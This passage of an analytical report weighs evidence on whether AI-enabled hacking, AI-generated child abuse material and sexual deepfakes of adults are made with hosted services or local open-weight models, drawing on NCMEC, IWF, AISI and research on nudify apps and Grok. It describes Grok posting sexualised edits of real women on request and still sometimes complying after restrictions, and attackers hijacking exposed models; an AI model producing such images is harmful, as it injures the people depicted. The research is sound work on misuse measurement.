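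Criminals do use exposed machines. Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded what strangers sent to it. The recordings, described in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), showed that one group had built an agent that looks for exposed models and uses them to plan and carry out break-ins. The model's owner pays for the computing, while the attackers stay anonymous and have no account for a provider to ban. Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed a similar use of an exposed model in June 2026.

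Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen credentials or probes for configuration files, and one attacker can send requests from many addresses, so these totals don't measure the number of attacks or attackers. The decoy shows that people are looking for exposed models, but not the rate of misuse.

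Hijacking complicates the estimate in two ways. A hijacked home server adds to the misuse of local hardware even though its owner did nothing wrong, so the misuse rates of local owners and local machines can differ. The attackers also sought company systems that lead to paid accounts with hosted services, so the same tool could switch between a stranger's local model and a stranger's account with a closed model.

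### How the capability gap steers misuse

Someone attempting a difficult task has a reason to want the best model, and the best models have mostly been closed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

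Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the institute's 70 short tasks, each of which tested a specific skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

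A gap of a few months can still be large if the best models improve quickly. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

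For people working at home, the gap is wider than these tests suggest, because the strongest open-weight models need more than a home computer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on a general index of ability. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. The most common models on the servers that SentinelLABS found were also small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. People who want the most capable models therefore have reason to use hosted services, even when those models are open-weight.

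However, AISI reports that the open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered its tests. An attacker may prefer a weaker open-weight model that cooperates to a stronger hosted one that refuses and whose provider might report the account. We would need evidence of which models hackers actually choose to know whether capability or weak safeguards matter more to them.

The gap between open and closed models probably matters little for easy tasks. AISI found that open models lagged by the same four months at all four levels of difficulty, including tasks for people with little security experience. But a lag affects an offender's choice only when the closed model can do the job and the open one can't. Mozilla estimated that, for software work, Opus 4.6 had this advantage over open models only on tasks that take a person between eight and twelve hours. Both could handle shorter tasks, and neither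 could handle longer ones. Newer models will have moved that range upwards.

Writing a phishing email or translating a propaganda post takes a person minutes, which is far below the band. SentinelLABS considers exposed servers, which mostly run small models, well suited to spam, phishing and disinformation, where volume matters more than the model's capability. AISI tested only hacking, so its results can't be extended to making images.

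For high-volume work, a model's price may matter more than its ability, and price doesn't clearly favour local models. At the developers' advertised prices, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are for hosted access, so a fraudster could save money by switching from Claude, a closed model, to DeepSeek, an open-weight one, without running anything locally.

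## Where is AI-generated child sexual abuse material made?

Most of the evidence on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI CSAM), which includes photographs of real children altered with AI, comes from two organisations whose findings seem to conflict. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Of the AI-linked reports it received in 2025 that describe what a user did, most concern hosted services. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed, judges that offenders prefer open-source models, which they can run on their own machines.

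### How a case reaches NCMEC

US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, only about 170,000 of them from members of the public, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

AI CSAM can enter these records in several ways. The operator of a hosted AI model may notice that a user has uploaded an abusive image, asked for one or received one. A social network or storage service may find a finished image in someone's account, or a person may come across one and report it. An image made on a home computer enters the records only if its maker stores it online, shares it or shows it to someone who reports it.

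Many hosted services are missing from the reports too. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the total. A small website that generates images and never checks them sends no reports. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC to identify companies that still weren't reporting after NCMEC had contacted them, and to say which of them had AI platforms that appeared in the content of reports. The answer would give a rough idea of how much misuse of hosted services their operators don't report.

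### What the 1.5 million reports contain

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-linked reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives this breakdown for 2025:

| Reports | Subject | Where the AI ran |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | Amazon's reports, with no information that police could act on | Not applicable: they came from scans of training data |
| 12,000+ | CSAM that other companies found in training data | Not applicable, for the same reason |
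| 7,000+ | Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | Open: a file in someone's possession could have come from anywhere |
| 30,000+ | Users trying to generate AI CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | Hosted |
| 145,000+ | Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | Hosted |
| 3,000+ | Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Open, though a company's own chatbot would be hosted |
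| 133,000+ | A link to AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | Unknown |

The roughly 175,000 reports in the two rows marked "hosted" all involve hosted tools, because a company can report an upload to an AI tool only if the tool ran where the company could see it. Local misuse would add almost nothing to these rows, however common it was.

Without the training-data reports, about 390,000 remain. Between 45% and 100% of them involved a hosted service, depending on how many of the open and unknown ones did. This range covers only what companies reported to NCMEC, so it is a poor measure of where people make AI CSAM.

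The rows add up to only about 1.43 million, so some 70,000 reports are missing from the breakdown. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) may explain the gap. It describes an index from Childlight, a child-safety institute, according to which NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports. The 133,000 unclear reports and the missing 70,000 add up to about that number.

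NCMEC also gives a combined figure of more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM. This adds the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000 together, but only the 7,000 clearly involve AI CSAM that exists. The 30,000 are attempts, many of which the service may have refused. The 145,000 are harder to interpret because NCMEC describes them in two ways. One page refers to people using AI "to engage or alter a CSAM file", while NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says "to alter or manipulate" such files. Under the first, broader wording, someone who uploaded an old abuse photograph to a chatbot might count even if no new image resulted.

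Attempts on a hosted service are visible even when they fail, but an attempt on a locally run model becomes visible only if it produces an image that is later found. Hosted services' share of attempts could therefore be much higher than their share of finished images.

### The Amazon reports

For about six months, many people mistakenly believed that Amazon's reports showed a surge in AI-generated abuse images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, traces the mistake to a New York Times article of July 2025. The article reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that such material was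 proliferating.

The newspaper published a correction the next day, explaining that the total included both finished material and attempts to create it, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. But Amazon's reports, which made up 78% of the total, concerned neither.

Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found child sexual abuse material while checking data it had gathered to train its models. The company's software computed a hash of each image and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. Such systems can accept near matches to catch resized copies of known images, but a looser setting also matches more innocent pictures. In The Star's reprint of the full article, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, an Amazon spokesperson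 says that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" and that none of its reports were of AI-generated material.

At that point, the 380,000 reports appeared to be matches to known photographs of real victims, with an unknown number of false alarms. Amazon then had people check the matches. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that April, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 training-data reports in all of 2025, of which 4,376 were confirmed CSAM. It retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%), which were false positives. If the same rate held in the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned real abuse material.

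Amazon scanned billions of items, so a small error rate is enough to produce that many false alarms. If it scanned two billion, a false match on one item in about 1,800 would account for all the retracted reports.

So the largest number in NCMEC's AI statistics is not evidence of whether people make AI CSAM with hosted or local models. Amazon also says it knows of no case in which its own models generated CSAM, but it would know only if it detected one or someone told it.

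Without Amazon's reports, about 105,000 of the 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 remain. OpenAI, which runs a hosted service, sent 75,027 reports in the same six months. If NCMEC counted all of those as AI-linked, OpenAI accounts for roughly 70% of the remainder.

### A form with one checkbox

The misreading lasted so long partly because the form companies use to file reports has a "Generative AI" checkbox but no standard way to explain how AI was involved. Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day the Bloomberg article appeared that a tick could mean a new AI-generated image, a text request for one, a known photograph uploaded as part of a prompt, or a known photograph found in training data. Companies can explain in a free-text box, but one that files hundreds of thousands of reports automatically may well not do so.

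Pfefferkorn's sharper criticism was that NCMEC already knew about the ambiguity. Its staff had discussed it with Pfefferkorn and colleagues in February 2025, five months before the New York Times article. Yet NCMEC later published a post about the "alarming increase" in AI-related reports without giving a breakdown or explaining that the box could mean several things.

NCMEC replied within a day or so that it was at an early stage of a multi-year project to modernise its reporting systems, which would allow more detailed reports. But companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so even a good form wouldn't guarantee informative reports. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC also said it had learned only the previous week that many of the matches were false.

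Both seem right. A checkbox for "found in training data" would have taken no extra effort to tick and prevented most of the confusion, but a more detailed form would not have made Amazon supply the missing files.

Pfefferkorn also concluded, more hopefully, that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". Pfefferkorn based this on a remark by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". But the breakdown NCMEC released two months later included about 400,000 reports even without Amazon's. McNulty may have been talking only about training data. Pfefferkorn was right that the spike was an illusion, but that doesn't show that the rest of the problem is small.

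Reporting has improved since then. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies, and NCMEC wrote in August that all eight had made substantive changes. According to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the files and the web addresses where it found them. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, now includes information about the prompt in reports that concern image generation.

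Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. These categories would help investigators, but they wouldn't record where the model ran. A field for the AI service involved, with "unknown" as an option, would be more useful for estimating the hosted share.

### Reports and the people behind them

xAI's figures show how far the number of reports can be from the number of offenders. The company sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, told the Senate that it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information by January 10, 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) describes this as a resubmission of all its past reports, which would mean about five reports per user. Police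 could originally do nothing with more than 90% of them, because they contained so little information about the user.

OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that it sends supplementary reports in especially serious cases. Its 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 covered 74,559 pieces of content, some of them duplicates. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. xAI's reports grew faster, with more than 127,000 in 2026 by April 22, nearly as many as in all of 2025. More misuse could explain both increases, but so could more users or better detection.

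xAI's reports for 2025 and OpenAI's for the first half of that year come to about 210,000. If NCMEC counted them all as AI-linked, these two companies sent more than half of the roughly 400,000 reports that did not come from Amazon. NCMEC's figures therefore depend heavily on how many people use a few large services and how thoroughly those services check.

### The files that companies did not label

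NCMEC's staff also examine the files that companies send, and the staff's labels are the part of NCMEC's data most likely to include images from local models. Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. Companies could not flag individual files as AI-generated until October 2023, but that probably explains little of the gap, since AI-linked reports were still rare that year.

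A more likely explanation is that social networks and storage services look for abuse material in general and have little reason to work out how someone made it. An image that someone made at home and uploaded would reach NCMEC through such a service, often without an AI label. Counts based on companies' own labels would then miss the files that might have come from local models.

The 158,000 still can't be divided between hosted and local models, because the label records that a file is AI-generated but not what generated it. The total also doesn't show how many different files people made, because NCMEC can receive the same file more than once. Of all the images that companies sent in 2025, AI-generated or not, 48% were unique.

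Staff must also recognise that an image is AI-generated. The IWF reports that its experts can sometimes tell only because they know the victim and know that the event in the picture never happened. If skilled offenders make the most realistic images, their images are the most likely to be mistaken for photographs and left out of the AI counts.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

IWF analysts look for abuse material on the ordinary web and the dark web, which people reach with software that hides their location. They also assess what members of the public send in. They therefore mostly see images after someone has posted them, whereas an AI company can see a request as it arrives.

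IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 491 reports containing realistic AI CSAM in 2025, up 154% from 193 in 2024. The 2025 reports contained 8,029 images and videos. The two-year total was 15,036, which implies about 7,000 in 2024, so the number of files rose by only about 15%. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the half-year figure as 6,310. The IWF cautions that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and the same must apply to its image total.

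These counts don't distinguish hosted from local models. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM" because they run locally, accept any request and have no meaningful moderation. Its main evidence about behaviour comes from dark-web forums, where analysts have seen offenders warn each other against cloud-based models because a company might identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use these models.

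The IWF defines cloud-based models by where they run, whether or not their developers have released the weights. The forum evidence is therefore more useful than evidence of a preference for open-source models would be, since people who avoid companies' servers are presumably running models themselves.

On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, some of them trained to imitate known victims. Customising a model normally requires access to its weights, so the files are good evidence that offenders use open-weight models. They are weaker evidence of how much material offenders make with them, because one popular model could be used to make thousands of images and another none. Some discussions about sharing models had tens of thousands of views, but view counts don't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made.

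The IWF suggests that the release of several open-source models in 2025 may have contributed to the sharp rise in videos, as offenders moved from still images to video. Its analysts have noticed this shift, but the IWF doesn't record it. The timing fits this explanation, but improvements in hosted video models that year might also have contributed.

### Why forums attract cautious offenders

People on dark-web forums already try to hide their identities, so they would probably not want to send illegal requests to a company that keeps records. The IWF says these communities, which value anonymity and control, avoid cloud-based models, but it does not claim that all offenders do.

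The forums' rules strengthen the bias. If a forum bans people for using hosted services, its remaining members either run models locally or hide their use of hosted ones. An analyst who reads the discussions would find almost no reports of hosted use, even if half the members had tried it.

Skill matters too, because the people who explain their methods to others are probably among the most experienced. The IWF says some images were made with powerful hardware and techniques that can take months to learn. Someone who alters a classmate's photograph with an app, of the kind that also produces sexual deepfakes of adults, doesn't need such a forum and would learn little of use there.

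On the ordinary web, by contrast, IWF analysts found commercial chatbot sites that generated illegal images alongside sexual conversations with simulated children. Members of the public had come across some of these sites through adverts on mainstream social media. The sites are hosted services whatever model they use, and visitors need no technical skill. The report also describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudifying" apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or circulated the images.

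Children's reports point to the same group. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves that they said someone had faked or manipulated. Some of the images may not involve AI, but many could have been made with an ordinary phone app, and a study of dark-web forums would miss those.

### What the foundation cannot see

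The IWF calls what it observes "only a partial view". Its analysts can't see models and images that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange over encrypted connections. It expects the number of models customised for abuse to be significantly greater than monitoring can detect.

That would make the IWF's counts too low for local models, but they also miss hosted misuse. If a hosted service refuses a request, or blocks the image and reports the user to NCMEC, nothing appears on the web for an analyst to find. The 175,000 reports that necessarily involve hosted services could therefore be almost entirely absent from the IWF's data. The two organisations' figures can't be added together or compared directly, and the difference between 8,029 files and hundreds of thousands of reports doesn't show which kind of model is more common.

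### Evidence from police and courts

Police can sometimes examine both an offender's computer and online accounts, so their records could show where the material is made better than either organisation's counts. The Washington Times (2026) reports that police have found offenders using all kinds of AI tools, from smaller platforms to open-source models. This confirms that both routes are in use, but the report gives no numbers to show which is more common.

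Even if police recorded the tool used in every case, the share involving hosted services would depend on how the cases began. Suppose that hosted services are involved in 95% of the cases that start with a company's report and 10% of those that start with an undercover operation on a forum. A force with 80 cases from companies and 20 from forums would record a hosted share of 78%, while a force with 20 from companies and 80 from forums would record 27%. Anyone publishing such data should therefore include the origin of each case as well as the tool.

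The law also affects which cases reach court. The IWF describes a recent US district court ruling that the Constitution may protect the purely private possession of AI CSAM, though not its production. If other courts follow it, prosecutors may drop some cases against people who kept images at home and shared none. Local models are probably overrepresented among those cases.

British law may have the opposite effect. When the IWF published its 2026 report, a bill that would make it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce child abuse images was close to final approval. Someone convicted of possessing such a model will usually have had a copy on their own device. Under such a law, the share of local models in court records could grow simply because prosecutors had a new offence to charge.

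### How both organisations could be right

Even if offenders split evenly between hosted services and local models, the two organisations could disagree because some offenders are easier to detect than others. AI companies would mostly report users of hosted services, while analysts who study forums would mostly find users of local models, and both could record every case correctly. Counting images instead of offenders would raise the local share if local users made more images each.

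NCMEC's data are good evidence about people who try to misuse large American services. xAI alone resubmitted reports on more than 28,000 users. Many may have tried once and failed, and the data can't show how many others avoided such services from the start. The IWF's judgement is credible for committed offenders who gather on the dark web. That group may be small but could produce a large share of the images. Applying that judgement to everyone who makes AI CSAM would require evidence about people who never visit such forums.

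NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI CSAM from 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. Such offenders don't need to search the internet for photographs or join a forum, and they might use either a phone app or a model at home. A study that recorded which tool each offender used would cover only a few hundred victims, but it would show how people outside the forums make this material.

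## How are sexual deepfakes of adults made?

Sexual deepfakes of adults are AI-made or AI-altered sexual images of real adults who did not agree to them. People make them with general-purpose services such as Grok, with models on their own computers, and with "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse images of children but not sexual deepfakes of adults, so no organisation has a collection of reports like NCMEC's. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who study the tools, or the places where people request and post the images.

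Nudify apps are hard to classify as hosted or local. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes the model, which generates the image, from the interface customers use to reach it. A customer uploads a photograph to someone else's website and gets a picture back, so the app is a hosted service and its operator could see every request. But the operator may be running an open-weight model on rented servers, so an analyst who identified the model from a picture could mistake the image for one made on a personal computer. The operator could refuse requests, but it earns its money by fulfilling them.

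### What researchers know about nudify apps

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudify websites in July 2024. They found the sites through campaign groups and articles that rank such sites, then recorded each one's features, prices and rules. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and only half told users anywhere that they needed the consent of the person in the photograph. An image cost $0.31 on average at the cheapest paid tier.

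For ethical reasons, the researchers uploaded no photographs, so they had no outputs to check for fingerprints. For evidence about the underlying models, they relied on the sites' own descriptions. Many sites said they had built on open-source models, which is plausible, but nobody tested it. Five of the 20 sites also sold access to their model through an API, so that other businesses could offer it under their own names. There may therefore be fewer systems generating the images than there are sites.

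The largest survey is *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online harms. In March 2026 the institute found 181 websites that let users turn photographs of real people into sexual images, and it looked up each site's registration, security certificate and network records. Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, served about 58% of the sites, apparently without knowing what they were for. These records show who delivers the web pages but not where the model runs, because an operator can rent graphics processors from a different company.

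The 181 sites had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Someone who tried three sites was probably counted three times, and many visitors may have left without making anything. Some of the sites were general tools for swapping faces or editing clothes, which also have harmless uses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The two totals don't show that traffic doubled, because the later study covered many more sites.

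Payments might be a better guide to how many images people make. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to people who brought it customers, at up to 40% of the revenue. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million, enough for about 21 million images at the average price that Gibson and colleagues found. The real number is probably lower, since people buy credits they never use and videos cost more. The number would be difficult to check, because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that some apparent card payments go through cryptocurrency intermediaries.

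### The Grok episode

In December 2025, xAI let Grok edit images on X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the edited image publicly beneath her post. Within days, many people were doing this.

This misuse was unusually easy to count on Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process as four steps: find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere else. Outsiders normally see only the last step, and only if the maker posts the image. On X, the request, the requester's account and the result were all in the same public thread, often with the original photograph. Outsiders could also count Grok's harmless images and calculate what fraction of its output was sexual. For most other misuse, only the operator knows the total output.

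Several groups sampled Grok's images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a sample of 20,000, collected without filtering by content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted and another to classify them as sexual or not. Its staff checked a selection by hand.

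| Source | Period sampled | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of adults or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| The New York Times | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations in which Grok fulfilled a request to sexualise a real person | About 3% |

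The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, which it scaled up to an estimate of 3 million among the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made. Because the sample was so large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The gap between this estimate and the newspaper's 1.8 million must have other causes, such as the different periods covered and the newspaper's counting only women.

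None of the January totals is a count of non-consensual images. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, or try to establish consent. Some of the images may show invented people, or users who edited pictures of themselves. But AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, which suggests that most users were not editing their own photographs.

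Automated sorting adds more uncertainty. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to look for conversations in which a user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and received one. The model flagged 2,643, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526, or 58%. If the CCDH's sorting was equally unreliable, its figure of 3 million would fall to about 1.7 million, though its program's sorting task was simpler.

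News reports also disagree about one estimate by a factor of 24. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's posts for a day in early January. TechSpot reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, while Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 as the total for the 24 hours. TechSpot's hourly figure is much more likely to be right, because the CCDH's estimate works out to about 11,400 an hour and the newspaper's to about 8,300.

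TechSpot compares Oh's figure with an average of 79 similar images an hour for the other leading websites combined. This 85-fold difference probably overstates how many more images Grok made than the nudify apps, because the 79 are likely to be only the images that outsiders could see, with customers keeping the rest private. The ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey had about 75,000 visits an hour that winter. If the two groups of sites are similar, 79 images an hour would mean only about one image for every 950 visits.

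### After xAI restricted Grok

xAI limited image generation on X to paying users on January 9. On January 14, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13–14. It also found that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. Their outputs are not automatically public, so anyone who moved there from X would have disappeared from the counts without leaving xAI's service.

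Governments responded quickly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia blocked access to Grok and that India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review the system. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These steps put pressure on the company but did not produce an official count to compare with the researchers' estimates.

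The misuse on X continued at a lower level. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 33,000 posts in February asking Grok to change a woman's appearance and more than 15,000 in March, but thought Grok had stopped complying. Fontana and colleagues checked the outputs and found that it still sometimes did. They confirmed 1,526 cases (3.05%) among 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

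The researchers could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. The share would be 3.0% if none of the missing images were sexual deepfakes and 5.8% if all of them were. Neither figure is comparable with the CCDH's 65%, which includes any sexualised image, whatever the user had requested. The fall that AI Forensics found is better evidence that the restrictions worked, because AI Forensics measured the same thing both times.

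The 1,526 cases of remaining misuse came from 839 accounts, and nine of those accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases. Months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, researchers told WIRED magazine that the filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums complained about the tighter rules, but their complaints don't show how many gave up and how many switched to a nudify app or a local model.

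### Downloadable models of real people

The best-known figures for local models come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of a large model-sharing site. It found 34,439 image-model variants tagged "Celebrity" by their makers, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded 14.9 million times in total. About 80% were LoRAs. Variants were usually named after the person they could depict, and some of these people were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

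The researchers also hand-labelled a narrower set of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on that site and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% targeted women. It is harder to tell how many were meant for making sexual images. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "nude", while 14.5% had "sexy". The site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, but some users may have wanted ordinary portraits.

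These download totals don't show how often people used the files or where they ran them. Hawkins and colleagues state that the number of images made isn't available from the sites.

The count also misses most private individuals, because current tools can work from a single photograph. An offender who targets a classmate or colleague no longer needs a special model, and so may leave no trace on a model-sharing site. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about a third of them videos. About 56% of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities.

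Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to infer which model had made each item. It attributed 42.4% of the images it assessed to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from Alibaba, based on a majority vote across five frames. They had no forum images with known sources to check these attributions against.

This is good evidence that open-weight models are common on the forum, but it doesn't show where they ran. Wan, for example, is also available through a paid API. The researchers also left out 2,363 images in which someone had altered only the clothed parts of a real photograph, because the detector often mistakes these for real. Most nudify apps advertise undressing a person in an existing photograph, so this exclusion may have removed many of the apps' images from the results.

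Other evidence suggests that much of the forum's material is made locally. Members shared links to 4,216 customised models and to guides for generating images and videos on a home computer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue likewise found that posts on 4chan directed people to software they could run themselves, whereas posts on X contained more than 5,700 direct links to commercial nudify sites. Studying only 4chan would probably lead to an overestimate of local use, and studying only X to an underestimate.

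### What takedown records leave out

Platforms remove many sexual deepfakes, but their records contain little information about how people made them. To request a removal under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, a victim has to identify the image, give contact details and state that it was published without their consent. The victim doesn't have to name the tool used to make the image, and usually couldn't. StopNCII, a service for victims of intimate-image abuse, calculates a hash of the image on the victim's own device and shares only the hash with platforms. This protects the victim's privacy and lets platforms find copies, but a hash can't be used to identify the model that made the image.

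The EU's public database of moderation decisions is more detailed. Platforms enter the type of content, the reason for the decision and whether they used automation, and they can mark content as synthetic media or a non-consensual deepfake. The database has no separate field for the tool that generated the content, but a platform that knows the tool could name it in the written explanation.

The numbers also depend on how victims complain. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removal. A victim who learned this might file a copyright complaint instead, and the removal would not appear in the statistics on sexual images.

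App stores can also remove a hosted service's app, but they have no control over a model that someone has already downloaded to a computer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found numerous nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but none when it used the same search terms in June.

### How the classification changes the share

Suppose that of 100 sexual deepfakes, people made 15 with mainstream services such as Grok, 60 with nudify apps and 25 with models on their own computers. If the apps count as hosted, the hosted share is 75%. If an analyst counts them as local because they run open-weight models, it is 15%. If the analyst leaves them out as unclassifiable, it is 15 out of 40, or about 38%. In general, with *M* images from mainstream services, *N* from nudify apps and *L* from local models,

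hosted share with apps as hosted = (*M* + *N*) / (*M* + *N* + *L*)

hosted share with apps as local = *M* / (*M* + *N* + *L*)

The two results differ by the apps' share of all images. Counting the apps as local is a mistake, because the customer's request goes to an operator who can read it. But counting them as hosted, which gives the 75%, could mislead readers into thinking that a company like OpenAI or xAI could have blocked three-quarters of the images. Reporting the apps separately, as 15% mainstream, 60% apps and 25% local, avoids both problems.

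Some cases would still be hard to classify as local or hosted. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services. Some sellers offered to train a custom model. Because buyers don't run the model themselves, only the seller knows whether they did the work on a home computer or through a hosted service.

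Existing figures can't replace the invented ones in this example. The nudify sites had 40.1 million visitors a month, and the "Celebrity" variants averaged about 570,000 downloads a month over the 26 months that Hawkins and colleagues covered. The following calculations leave out mainstream services and ignore the difference in dates. If 1% of visitors made one image each and every download led to ten sexual images on a home computer, the sites would account for 7% of the images. If 10% of visitors made five images each and every download led to only one, the sites would account for 97%.

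## Which models are used in cyber operations?

Hacking tools sometimes contain a record of where their model ran, which deepfakes almost never do. A malicious program that sends requests to a model needs the model's address, which investigators can read if they obtain the program. Investigators have also found hackers' servers left open to the internet, with settings and transcripts still on them. Most of this evidence points to hosted services, but careful hackers who run models locally are probably the least likely to leave any. Criminals' advertisements and the style of finished code are much weaker evidence.

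### Programs that call a model while running

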